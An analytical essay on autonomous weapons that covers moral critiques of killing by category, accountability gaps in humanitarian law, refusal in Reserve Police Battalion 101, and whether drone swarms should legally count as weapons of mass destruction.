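Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that some of the worst mass killings were cold and systematic rather than driven by rage. The killers sorted people into categories, divided up the work so that nobody felt fully responsible, and ignored individual differences that might have shown a person should live. Renic and Schwarz see the same process in autonomous weapons, which have to classify people before attacking them.

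Their earliest detailed case is the Second Boer War, in which British forces hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot and counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Because civilians could sustain the guerrillas, the British also swept them from the countryside. In the Nazi camps, guards made prisoners wear coloured triangles that showed their assigned category, such as political prisoner, Jew or homosexual. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a possible enemy.

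The American drone programme is the most recent case cited. Officials at first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-ranking terrorists, but that standard loosened as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. One intelligence source said analysts thought of a target as a "selector", the item of data they used to track him, and stopped using his name.

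Renic and Schwarz borrow three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in killing. Authorisation is when someone in authority approves the violence, so the people below feel the moral question is settled. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, and each person attends to the details of his own. Dehumanisation puts the victims outside the group to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify all three, because operators defer to a computer whose reasoning they can't follow, have less to decide, and deal with people as data.

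They deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide, and describe the resemblance as an "echo". Their examples also show that people have killed by category without autonomous weapons. The drone programme is the most useful comparison, because the people running it claimed to be selective and their standard for choosing targets still loosened. A profile might make such loosening easier, since an owner could widen it from named commanders to "military-age males" by changing a few settings. Renic told the Vienna conference that he feared this category would become part of a weapon's software.

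The comparison also fits less well because Kelman was explaining how leaders overcome the moral inhibitions of the many people who do the killing. An autonomous weapon has no inhibitions, so its owner needs to persuade far fewer people. Renic and Schwarz's account of what happens to operators may therefore apply more to software such as Lavender, with which officers still approved attacks, than to a weapon that needs hardly any operators.

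### Dignity, discrimination and policing

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would wrong their victims even if they never made a mistake. Respect for human dignity requires whoever takes a life to understand its value, which a machine can't do. The developers also reduce possible victims to data long before the attack, so no one considers the particular person, either when the profile is written or when the weapon strikes.

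Like an autonomous weapon, a gunner who shells a distant trench doesn't consider each soldier in it. Human Rights Watch could answer that the gunner knows he is killing people now and can stop. That difference is real but one of degree, since a commander who launches an autonomous weapon also knows that it will kill. The dignity argument matters most for a weapon that kills only lawful targets, because the other objections to that weapon are weaker. It adds little to the case against genocide. Christof Heyns, the late UN expert whom Human Rights Watch quotes on dignity, gave "many massacres" as examples of treating people as though they had no value, and people carried out those massacres.

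Human Rights Watch's argument about discrimination mostly concerns biased recognition and training data that might lead software to classify young men as fighters. Fixing the bias would protect many bystanders. But the hypothetical weapon that kills one ethnic group without error has no such bias. It discriminates because its owner programmed it to, and more accurate data would only help the owner target that group.

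Human Rights Watch is more persuasive about the use of these weapons outside war. In war, an army may attack an enemy soldier because of his status, even if he threatens nobody at that moment. Under UN standards, by contrast, police may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they should try less extreme means first. A person's match to a profile can't show that killing them now is the only way to save someone else. Police who used profiles to select people to kill would therefore break the law even if the weapon never misidentified anyone.

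The same reasoning applies to protests, where a few people may turn violent in a largely peaceful crowd. The UN Human Rights Committee said in its General Comment No. 37 of 2020 that the police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly. Human Rights Watch also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who warns that the threat of automated violence alone could keep a tyrant in power. If people stayed at home out of fear, the weapons might hardly ever fire, and the number of deaths would be a poor measure of the harm.

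### Whether existing law is enough

Some defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the acts people fear are already crimes, whatever the means. Renic and Schwarz attribute versions of this argument to Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller. By their account, Baker regards the weapons as tools people can use well or badly, and Heller says they only execute targeting rules people have programmed. Arkin also thought that existing humanitarian law appeared, at first glance, to cover the use of these weapons. He doubted that anyone could enforce a ban and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139.

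The reply is correct that the law forbids deliberate mass killing. The Genocide Convention applies in peace and war, and to rulers, officials and private individuals. It also makes conspiracy and attempts punishable, so the planners would be guilty even if every weapon failed to take off. Because they chose the group to be killed, they would have no obvious defence in the fact that a machine chose the individual victims.

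The reply is weaker when the weapon does something its user did not intend. Renic and Schwarz say it is true but incomplete to view the weapons as neutral tools, partly because developers have to train modern AI systems as well as program them, and the systems may not work as intended in the confusion of war. The Protocol forbids an attack if its expected harm to civilians would be excessive. For the corresponding war crime, the Rome Statute requires the attacker to have known that the harm would be "clearly excessive". A commander who launched an unpredictable weapon, hoping it would not cause such harm, might therefore take part in an unlawful attack without committing that crime.

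The rule on command responsibility may not fill the gap. It makes commanders answerable for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but it was written for human subordinates. A machine can't commit a crime, so its commander would have no crime to answer for under it. Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons would leave victims without an effective remedy. Arkin says that a human being must always bear responsibility, but a particular person's responsibility could be hard to prove in court.

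States party to the Protocol must also check whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". This check might stop a weapon that could never be used lawfully. But if a weapon can load different profiles, a state might approve it for attacking tanks and later give it a profile of people. The check would then help only if the state treated the new profile as a new weapon or method of warfare.

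Banning an act is also different from controlling the means of committing it. Murder is illegal everywhere, yet many governments also restrict guns, because a law against murder does little to deter people who don't expect to be punished. The parties to the Genocide Convention promised to prevent genocide as well as punish it, and limits on weapons could be one way to prevent it. Whether such limits would be worthwhile depends partly on whether autonomous weapons remove some other obstacle to mass murder.

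### Soldiers who refuse

One possible obstacle to such killing is the conscience of the people who have to do it. Human Rights Watch argues that empathy gives most people a resistance to killing that no machine could share. Russell describes autonomous weapons as well suited to repression because they are immune to bribery and pleas for mercy. A ruler would have to call off a massacre if enough soldiers refused to carry it out, and autonomous weapons would remove that risk.

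The best-known test of this idea comes from Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that took part in the Holocaust in occupied Poland. Such battalions had about 500 men (Browning 1991). In July 1942 the unit received orders to murder the Jews of the town of Józefów, except the able-bodied men. According to Australian Book Review, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to go on, and twelve accepted. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Browning's book on the battalion, *Ordinary Men*, Trapp wept over the order, and the rest of his men killed 1,500 women, children and old people.

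About 2.4% of the battalion had stepped out, leaving roughly 488 for the shooting. Trapp had offered them a way out, so most could not have claimed they killed under threat of death. Had the Rome Statute existed, it would have given them no defence of superior orders either. Trapp was in a better position than any of them to stop the massacre, and he passed the order on even though it horrified him.

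But the figure of twelve understates the reluctance. LitCharts' study guide to *Ordinary Men* describes a Lieutenant Buchmann who refused from the beginning to shoot anyone and eventually asked for a transfer to Hamburg. Other men dropped out later. According to the guide, many of them did not grasp the reality until they saw where they were to shoot their victims or had already taken part in an execution. Officers excused most of those who asked, though one officer refused at first. Some men hid or pretended to be busy. These details come largely from postwar interrogations, in which the former policemen had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance.

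The men who dropped out late changed their minds when they came close to the killing, and a person who launches autonomous weapons from far away might never have that experience. At the Vienna conference, the computer scientist Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni similarly said that distance hides the consequences of automated killing from the people who use the weapons. Taking soldiers out of a massacre would therefore remove both their chance to refuse beforehand and the shock that made some men stop.

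But the refusals at Józefów did not stop the massacre, because the battalion had far more men than it needed. Refusal is perhaps more useful as a source of leaks. If each participant refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people refuses is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If people refused at the battalion's initial rate of 2.4%, a plot that needed 42 people to review its attacks would have about a 64% chance of at least one refusal. If autonomous weapons meant the plot needed only three people, the chance would be about 7%. The real chances would differ because people copy each other and plotters choose accomplices they trust. Someone who refuses may also keep quiet.

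Engineers could try to restore a check on mass killing by designing weapons that refuse unlawful orders. One objection Arkin lists to his own proposal is that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse. A government planning genocide would have a strong reason to remove such a feature, or to buy weapons without it. It could also choose and indoctrinate its soldiers, but it couldn't change them all at once, as it could change the weapons with a software update.

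Conscience had not prevented the killings, and the courts later punished few of the killers. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, only four members of the battalion faced legal consequences in the years just after the war, for killing 78 Poles in another town. West German prosecutors brought fourteen others to trial in 1967. Most were convicted, but only five received prison terms, of five to eight years, which the courts later reduced.

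## What the law means by conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction

The policemen at Józefów murdered 1,500 people with rifles, which lawyers call conventional weapons however many people they kill. A canister of nerve gas is a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) even if nobody ever opens it. Part of the reason is that UN diplomats, who first defined WMD to divide work between two commissions, did so mainly by listing kinds of weapon.

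### Where the UN definition comes from

The UN definition of weapons of mass destruction names atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers later weapons with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons.

The primary documents point to 1948 as the date of the UN definition of weapons of mass destruction, but writers on drone swarms give other dates. Kallenborn attributes it to the General Assembly in 1946, and he repeats the date in *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020). Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, quotes it from General Assembly resolution 32/84-B of 1977 (Viveros Álvarez, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*).

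In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly asked a new commission on atomic energy to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but it did not say what those other weapons were. A different body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, defined weapons of mass destruction in a resolution it adopted on 12 August 1948. The French text is in the United Nations' *Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948), and the library record for that document, the United Nations' *Commission for Conventional Armaments* (1948), confirms the date. *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), a chapter by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in the UN's disarmament yearbook, also traces the definition to 1948.

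The commission needed the definition to settle what it could discuss, since atomic energy belonged to the other commission. The American delegation proposed it in 1947 for that purpose. In the 1948 resolution, the commission told the Security Council that it had authority over all armaments and armed forces except atomic weapons and WMD, and it defined WMD.

The Soviet and American delegations disagreed over whether to separate atomic from conventional disarmament, but neither side's argument was about how many people a weapon has to kill. The Soviet delegation objected that the split was artificial and would end in deadlock, and pointed out that the General Assembly had linked the two in December 1946. The American delegate replied that atomic energy needed separate treatment because the process that releases it also produces the explosive for a bomb.

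Conventional weapons were therefore all weapons not on the diplomats' list, and the law still has no better general definition. The CCW restricts "certain conventional weapons" but does not define "conventional". No treaty gives a general definition of "non-conventional weapon" either, though people who use the phrase usually mean a WMD.

The 1977 resolution repeated the 1948 definition almost word for word. This gave the definition the support of far more states, although a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind them. The choice of date matters in practice only for the clause on future weapons, which needs a starting point. A weapon invented in 1960 would count as a future weapon if the starting point is 1948, but not if it is 1977.

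### The clause on future weapons

A new kind of weapon could join the list only through this last clause, and its wording leaves a good deal open.

It covers weapons "developed in the future", or "discovered" in the French text, so it excludes those that armies already had in 1948, such as rifles, landmines and incendiary bombs, however many people they kill.

The word "destructive" must cover killing people without knocking down buildings, because that is what nerve gas and anthrax do. But the weapons on the list kill very different numbers of people. Kallenborn's estimates for the Nagasaki bomb run from 39,000 to more than 50,000 dead. Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to about 5,000 people, and Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13. A new weapon only has to be comparable with the atomic bomb *or* one of the others, so a government can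 choose a chemical weapon as the comparison if it wants a low threshold, or the bomb if it wants a high one.

Kallenborn thinks this makes the definition useless for separating WMD from other arms. He cites the case of Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident assassinated in London in 1978 with a pellet of ricin, a plant toxin, fired or injected from an umbrella. He argues that if a weapon that kills one man is on the list, then everything from a handgun to a tank has a comparable effect.

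His argument proves less than he suggests. Handguns and tanks existed long before 1948, so the clause doesn't cover them. The clause also compares the characteristics of weapons, which suggests the test is how much harm a kind of weapon can do, rather than how much it did on one occasion. He is right, though, that the clause sets no minimum.

It also does not address quantity. One atomic bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima, while one gas shell might kill a few soldiers, so an army would have to fire a great many shells to cause mass destruction. If a thousand gas shells can count together, it is hard to see why a thousand of some newer weapon could not. But if quantity alone were enough, a new model of rifle would become a WMD once a government had bought enough of them.

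No court or committee has the job of deciding which inventions meet the clause, and states have not agreed to add any new type of weapon to the list under it.

### Twenty definitions in one government

Agencies of the US government do not agree on the meaning of WMD even among themselves. Seth Carus, a scholar at the US National Defense University, found 20 definitions in use there. Kallenborn's summary of the survey gives six groups:

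1. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
2. The same three plus radiological weapons, together known as CBRN.
3. CBRN weapons plus high explosives.
4. CBRN weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people.
5. Any weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people, whether CBRN or not.
6. Weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which may include other means of massive disruption such as cyberattacks.

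The underlying disagreement is whether to define WMD by type of weapon or by effect. Groups 1 to 3 define WMD by type, groups 5 and 6 mostly by effect, and group 4 requires both. Carus preferred the UN definition to any of these.

The US Department of Defense uses a definition from group 4. *The Interagency’s “WMD” Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes this definition, which covers CBRN weapons capable of "a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". It excludes the means of transport if that is a separable part of the weapon. So if a drone carried a flask of nerve gas, the gas would be the WMD and the drone only its vehicle. Viveros Álvarez takes the same view of drones that carry CBRN weapons.

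### Hard cases for both kinds of definition

A definition by type is easy to apply. An inspector who finds nerve agent in a shell can classify it without estimating how many people it would kill. But the definition makes the pellet that killed Markov a weapon of mass destruction, although it killed only one person. Kallenborn complains that terms such as CBRN put a criminal's acid attack in the same class as a government's chemical weapons programme. He also thinks that radiological weapons, which pose little risk of immediate harm, are better described as weapons of mass disruption. A list of types alone can't settle whether to add a new weapon, because it doesn't include the reasons for its existing entries.

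Defining WMD by effect gives a reason for including a weapon, but it makes the category too broad. In one night in March 1945, American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, about as many as died at Hiroshima on the lower estimates. The raid was certainly mass destruction, but it involved nearly 300 aircraft, and no single fire bomb could have done much more than burn down a house or two. Whether an incendiary bomb is a WMD by effect therefore depends on whether we measure the effect of one bomb or of the whole raid. Governments still treat incendiaries as conventional, and one of the CCW's protocols restricts their use near civilians.

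The hijackers of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people with airliners, which are weapons only when someone uses them that way. Kallenborn similarly argues that terrorists might cause mass casualties by attacking a chemical plant that stores lethal gas, but that this doesn't make the plant a WMD.

In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The total was so large because so many people took part, and each killer had to stand next to the victim. The total number of deaths can't be the only test, because the machete would then rank with the atomic bomb. Landmines raise the same problem over a longer period, since a mine usually kills or maims one or two people, and casualties become very large only when added up over decades and across many countries.

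Anyone who defines WMD by effect has to specify how many deaths count, how much of the weapon may be used to cause them, over what period, and by how many people. Viveros Álvarez looks for this missing standard in opinions by two judges of the International Court of Justice. In 1996 Judge Shahabuddeen stressed that a single use of a nuclear weapon could "kill millions". In 2016 Judge Cançado Trindade wrote that WMD cause unnecessary suffering and that nobody can limit their effects to military targets.

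The phrase "single use" is helpful because it would exclude both the machete and the mine. But the opinions are weak authority for a general definition, since both judges were dissenting and both cases concerned nuclear weapons. No chemical weapon has killed millions of people in one use, so a test based on that number would remove most of the UN's list.

### An ordinary bomb in American criminal law

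One American definition is much broader than the others, and people have been imprisoned under it. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use a WMD without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death if anyone dies. The section's definition of a WMD covers weapons that work through toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous radiation, as well as "any destructive device as defined in section 921".

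American criminal law counts destructive devices as WMD, so the term covers ordinary bombs and hand grenades. Section 921 of the U.S. Code defines a destructive device as any explosive, incendiary or poison gas bomb, grenade or mine, or any rocket or missile above a very small size. It sets no minimum size for bombs. Federal prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a WMD after he helped to plant two pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013. They also charged Zacarias Moussaoui of al-Qaeda with conspiring to use airliners as WMD.

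In 1998 Congress excluded chemical weapons from the federal crime of using a WMD, because another statute dealt with them, and it brought them back in 2004. During those six years the crime covered pipe bombs but not nerve gas.

Congress wrote the section to punish terrorists, and it does not affect which weapons a government may build or own. A grenade already fits its definition of a WMD, so a drone carrying one would too, whether a pilot or software had chosen the victim. Russell's micro-drones might therefore count as WMD in an American court, but only in this sense.

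The table compares the results. The last column shows whether the weapon fits section 2332a, regardless of where the attack took place or who ordered it.

| Case | WMD by type? | WMD by effect? | Within the UN definition? | Within section 2332a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin pellet, London, 1978 | Yes | No, one death | Yes, on the list | Yes |
| Fire bombs, Tokyo, 1945 | No | Yes, if the whole raid counts | No, older than 1948 | Yes |
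| Hijacked airliners, 2001 | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes, according to prosecutors |
| Machetes, Rwanda, 1994 | No | Only if the whole campaign counts | No, older than 1948 | No |
| Anti-personnel mines | No | Only if decades of casualties count | No, older than 1948 | Yes |
| Pressure-cooker bombs, Boston, 2013 | No | No, three deaths | No | Yes |

No case gets the same answer in all four columns.

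### What the label changes in international law

If all states agreed to call a new weapon a WMD, very few treaties would begin to apply to it, because most treaties name the weapons they cover.

| Instrument | Weapons it covers | Main duty | Would the label extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Poison gas and bacteriological weapons | Not to use them in war | No |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons and any other WMD | Not to place them in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space | Yes |
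| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons | Not to spread them beyond five states | No |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons and any other WMD | Not to place them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological and toxin weapons | Not to develop or possess them | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Not to develop, possess or use them | No |
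| Security Council resolution 1540, 2004 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery | To keep them from non-state actors | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Nuclear weapons | Not to develop, possess or use them | No |

The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty use the term WMD without defining it, which is why Kallenborn and Viveros Álvarez both cite them. Most states still support the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing WMD in orbit. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that the General Assembly reaffirmed it in December 2024 by 167 votes to 4, with Russia among those against.

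Kallenborn writes that if armed autonomous swarms were WMD, states could not use them in space or on the seabed. That overstates the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which forbid placing such weapons there. A missile may cross space on its way to a target without breaking the first treaty, and an underwater drone that swims above the seabed is not placed on it. He also cites the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which expired in 2009.

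He is probably right that machines suit both places, since they need no air or food. But a government could build, store and launch the small drones that Russell fears without using either place. Even in space, the label might have little effect, because neither treaty gives a court the power to decide when parties disagree about whether a weapon is a WMD.

Both Kallenborn and Viveros Álvarez also mention resolution 1540, which is binding on every UN member. Viveros Álvarez describes it as a call to prevent the proliferation of WMD, and Kallenborn adds radiological weapons to its scope. But its duties cover only "nuclear, chemical or biological weapons" and their means of delivery, which leaves out radiological weapons and new types of WMD. It counts "unmanned systems" as means of delivery only if they are specially designed to carry one of those three kinds of weapon. The resolution would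 therefore cover a drone designed to spread nerve gas but not one that carried explosives, even if states called the latter a WMD.

The separate treaties on each weapon provide even less basis for calling autonomous weapons WMD. The United Nations' *First Committee Sends Six Texts on Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes the texts that the UN disarmament committee approved in 2024, including individual ones on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol. Each of those agreements has its own members and its own definition, and a state would not violate any of them by arming itself with a hundred thousand autonomous drones.

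Classifying a weapon as a weapon of mass destruction achieves little by itself, as two weapons on the UN list show. Diplomats put radiological weapons on the list in 1948, yet in 2023 France told a United Nations committee that it welcomed work on proposals to prohibit them. Nuclear weapons are first on the list, yet five states possess them under a treaty that recognises those states' special position. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice observed that states had until then outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments, and it found no complete ban on the use of nuclear weapons in general international law.

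The Rome Statute similarly makes it a war crime to use poison or poison gas, but it has no crime of using a WMD. Viveros Álvarez notes that early negotiators proposed one and dropped it. The Statute's provision on inherently indiscriminate weapons depends on a list that states have never agreed on. A commander who used an autonomous weapon to murder civilians would face the same charges whether or not the weapon counted as a WMD.

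Viveros Álvarez thinks the label would do more than this, because WMD by definition cause widespread harm and so any use of one would have the scale that crimes against humanity require. That is true only if WMD are defined by their effects. The ricin pellet killed one man, and an army that fired gas at enemy soldiers in a desert would commit a war crime without attacking a civilian population. Prosecutors would still have to prove the wider attack on civilians, whatever the weapon's category.

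Elsewhere she concedes that the label might bring no immediate restrictions. She and Kallenborn hope it would lead states to negotiate new treaties. It might, but any ban would come from those treaties and bind only the states that joined them.

### The UN item on new types of WMD

The UN has a standing procedure for weapons that might be added to the list. In 1975 the Soviet Union, which had opposed the original definition, persuaded the General Assembly to consider a ban on new types of WMD and new systems of such weapons. The Soviet government wanted one general ban. Western governments preferred to negotiate about particular weapons once they appeared, partly because nobody could verify a ban on weapons that did not yet exist.

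The Western approach prevailed in practice. Belarus now sponsors the item, which comes back every three years. Earlier versions of its resolution asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to keep the subject under review. If the Conference identified a new type of WMD, it was to recommend talks on it. The Conference works by consensus, so a single member could stop it from identifying a new type.

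BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, reported on 3 November 2026 that the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had adopted the latest version with 177 states in favour. The 20 sponsors included Russia, China, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. BelTA based its report on a statement by the Belarusian foreign ministry and did not mention autonomous weapons or AI.

In November 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, as one of eight texts on conventional weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The grouping shows that diplomats expect to find the subject under conventional weapons, though it reflects how the committee organises its agenda and is not a legal ruling.

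The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* describes two texts on AI that the Assembly adopted in December 2025. The Assembly voted 167 to 5 to arrange informal talks in Geneva about military AI. It also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. That second resolution still treats the nuclear warhead as the WMD, and AI as a possible danger to control over it.

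Belarus and Russia, the main backers of the item on new types of WMD, have shown little wish to raise autonomous weapons under it, although it looks like an obvious place to do so. Both voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia also voted against the 2025 text on military AI, while Belarus abstained.

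## The arguments for and against classing these weapons as weapons of mass destruction

States have not added autonomous weapons to the UN's list of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and the case for doing so comes from a handful of individual writers. Kallenborn gave the fullest version in a 2020 study for the US Air Force. He concludes that the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS), which moves and chooses its targets by itself, is a WMD, but that drone swarms as a class are not. Stuart Russell and Jimena Viveros Álvarez also favour the label, for other reasons. Kallenborn's objection that the weapons can't tell people apart is hard to reconcile with Russell's greatest fear, which is of weapons able to do so.

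### Kallenborn's three tests

Since the existing definitions of WMD conflict, Kallenborn doesn't choose between them. He asks why governments treat these weapons separately at all. The United States, for example, has one agency that prepares its military for WMD and another office that tries to detect them at home. He finds three reasons for the separation, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

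1. WMD differ from conventional weapons in how much harm they do, in the moral objections people have to them, and in how they injure.
2. An AFADS could cause mass casualties.
3. An AFADS cannot adequately tell civilians from military targets, so it is open to the same moral objection as WMD.
4. An AFADS injures people by ordinary means, such as explosions and bullets.
5. Passing the tests of harm and morality is enough.
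6. An AFADS is therefore a WMD.

For the test of harm, he cites the First World War, in which chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties but only about 90,000 deaths. Armies needed years and a great deal of gas to do this, which supports his case because it means that a weapon already on the UN's list may do mass harm only in large quantities. He doesn't claim that any swarm has caused such harm, only that a swarm could grow past any threshold a government chose. Whether anyone could build one that large cheaply is much less certain. He also doesn't think a tiny swarm is a counterexample, since almost any WMD can come in a trivial amount.

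The moral test concerns harm that an attacker can't confine to military targets. Wind may carry gas into a town, and a nuclear blast is too big to hit only soldiers. Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who thinks a WMD is by its nature "geared to violation of the principle of discrimination", whereas conventional bombing need not be as indiscriminate as the raids on Dresden and Tokyo. Kallenborn argues that a swarm raises no new moral problem if its operators choose the targets, because it is then much like any other long-range weapon. But the software of an AFADS would have to tell whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake, whether a man with a rifle is a farmer, and whether a soldier is too sick or badly hurt to fight.

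These mistakes are more dangerous when the weapon can move. South Korea's automated gun turret is fixed in place in the demilitarised zone, where hardly any civilians go. Kallenborn imagines a similar turret on the Antarctic ice, which would threaten almost nobody unless it were put on wheels and drove into a research station.

Kallenborn also responds to Arkin's hope that robots might one day spare civilians better than soldiers do. Arkin expects a robot to hold its fire because it has no life to protect, but Kallenborn argues that an army that has paid for the robot will not want to lose it. He adds that freedom from anger and bias helps only if the robot's judgement is otherwise close to a person's, which in 2020 he did not expect soon.

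He finds no similarity on the third test. A bomb has the same effects whether or not a drone carries it, whereas biological weapons spread disease, chemical weapons may choke people or disrupt their nerves, and nuclear and radiological weapons emit radiation. These effects call for special defences such as vaccines, protective suits and radiation detectors, and some continue long after the attack.

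Kallenborn never explains why passing two of the three tests is enough. In his favour, the UN's list includes radiological weapons, which he says don't easily cause mass casualties, so a weapon doesn't have to pass every test to be listed.

Landmines pose a problem for Kallenborn's tests, though this is an inference from the tests, not a published criticism. A hundred thousand anti-personnel mines can kill or maim a great many people, and they can't distinguish a soldier from a child. If those two tests were enough, mines would be WMD too. Kallenborn could reply that mines, like the turret, stay where soldiers put them. That reply is only partly convincing, because civilians walk into old minefields for decades after the soldiers have left.

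### What he concedes

Kallenborn accepted that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD. In an article two months later, he placed them alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly the smallest nuclear weapons.

Kallenborn also thinks these weapons would make a poor deterrent. A government that threatens retaliation needs its enemy to believe the retaliation will work, but he cites a count of 537 systems on the market for countering aerial drones. A large swarm is also noisy and easy to see, which would give the target time to prepare. He considers nuclear weapons a more reliable deterrent.

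Yet he rates swarms as highly effective against infantry and crowds of civilians, who have little or no protection. This is consistent with his doubts about deterrence, because a weapon that can massacre unprotected people may still be too weak against a well-armed state to deter it. It also strengthens the comparison with chemical weapons, which he likewise thinks are most useful against people without protective equipment.

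His most awkward concession on size is that a swarm with a single armed drone would technically count as an AFADS. He therefore proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions, much like the firepower scores used in war games. In its simplest form the score would be

*n*₁*f*₁ + *n*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *n* is the number of drones with one kind of munition and each *f* is that munition's firepower. Kallenborn uses 1,000 drones, each with the explosive of one hand grenade, as a provisional threshold for mass destruction. He calls for modelling to find a less arbitrary number, and admits that under a treaty limit of 1,000 drones a government might simply build a swarm of 999.

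The score would measure only firepower. A piloted fleet would score the same as an autonomous one with the same munitions, and a swarm that hunted people could score lower than one that attacked tanks, because destroying tanks takes bigger bombs. A threshold of this kind could mark when a swarm was large enough to worry about, but the argument for classing it as a WMD would still depend on the moral test.

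Kallenborn's last concession weakens this part of his argument most. He says that AFADS will be morally indiscriminate "in the near term" but that future technology may change this. He cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected machines to be capable of at most limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Kallenborn's shorter article for the Modern War Institute calls AFADS "inherently" unable to distinguish civilian from military targets, but adds that this may change if software approaches human intelligence.

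A flaw is not inherent if a software update might fix it. By contrast, a nuclear bomb dropped on a city will kill civilians no matter how accurate its guidance becomes, because its blast is far larger than any military target there. In the abstract of a later chapter, Kallenborn goes further than the study and calls drone swarms "new weapons of mass destruction" without limiting the claim to autonomous ones.

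### One order and an intact city

Russell came to the label "weapons of mass destruction" through his worry about swarms. In the Zeta Alpha interview *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he recalls that this worry came from thinking about how small weapons could become, and that he did not really agree with the arguments Human Rights Watch first sent him. He gives the example of toy quadcopters he had bought for his children in China, which were about 2.5 centimetres across and cost around $2.50.

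He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that autonomous weapons would be "very much more useful than nuclear weapons" because their owner could choose victims by ethnicity, gender or age, and would not be left with a radioactive wasteland. In the Future of Life Institute podcast with Kallenborn, he described an intact city with working industry, under the attacker's physical control, as one of the ideal outcomes of warfare. A swarm might achieve this by killing only a small fraction of the inhabitants as a demonstration of power, then staying over the city to control everyone else.

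The term "mass destruction" fits swarms poorly, because their advantage over a nuclear weapon is that they destroy so little property. That doesn't rule out the label, since nerve gas also kills people without destroying buildings and is classed as a weapon of mass destruction. Using swarms to control a city through fear is harder to compare with anything on the UN's list. An occupying army can do the same with tanks and checkpoints, which aren't considered WMD.

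The media scholar Jutta Weber supports Russell in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023). She points out that in the *Slaughterbots* sales pitch, the half of the city to be killed is "the bad half", and that the drones find their victims through social media profiles. Weber thinks the WMD label helps people picture the real danger, which is software following its owner's criteria rather than a conscious machine like the Terminator. She says swarms could easily become WMD, but she bases this largely on the film and on Russell, so she adds little evidence about how many people they could kill.

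Russell draws his closest historical comparison with biological weapons. He told the Lords committee that biologists had warned President Lyndon Johnson that a successful American programme would create weapons that were cheap and easy to make, and likely to be used against the United States. He thinks autonomous weapons would undermine the security of major powers in the same way. This is a good reason for those powers to control the weapons, whether or not they are classed as conventional.

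His idea that one person could order a massacre also needs to be more precise, because one person can already do that. A president, for example, can order an air raid. Autonomy changes how many other people are needed to carry out the order. A rough measure of this is the number of deaths divided by the number of people at the scene who did the killing. At Józefów, about 488 policemen shot 1,500 people, or about three each. The bomber that attacked Hiroshima had a crew of 12, so even the lowest estimate of 90,000 deaths gives 7,500 per crew member. If three people launched 10,000 autonomous weapons and one in ten weapons killed someone, the figure would be about 333.

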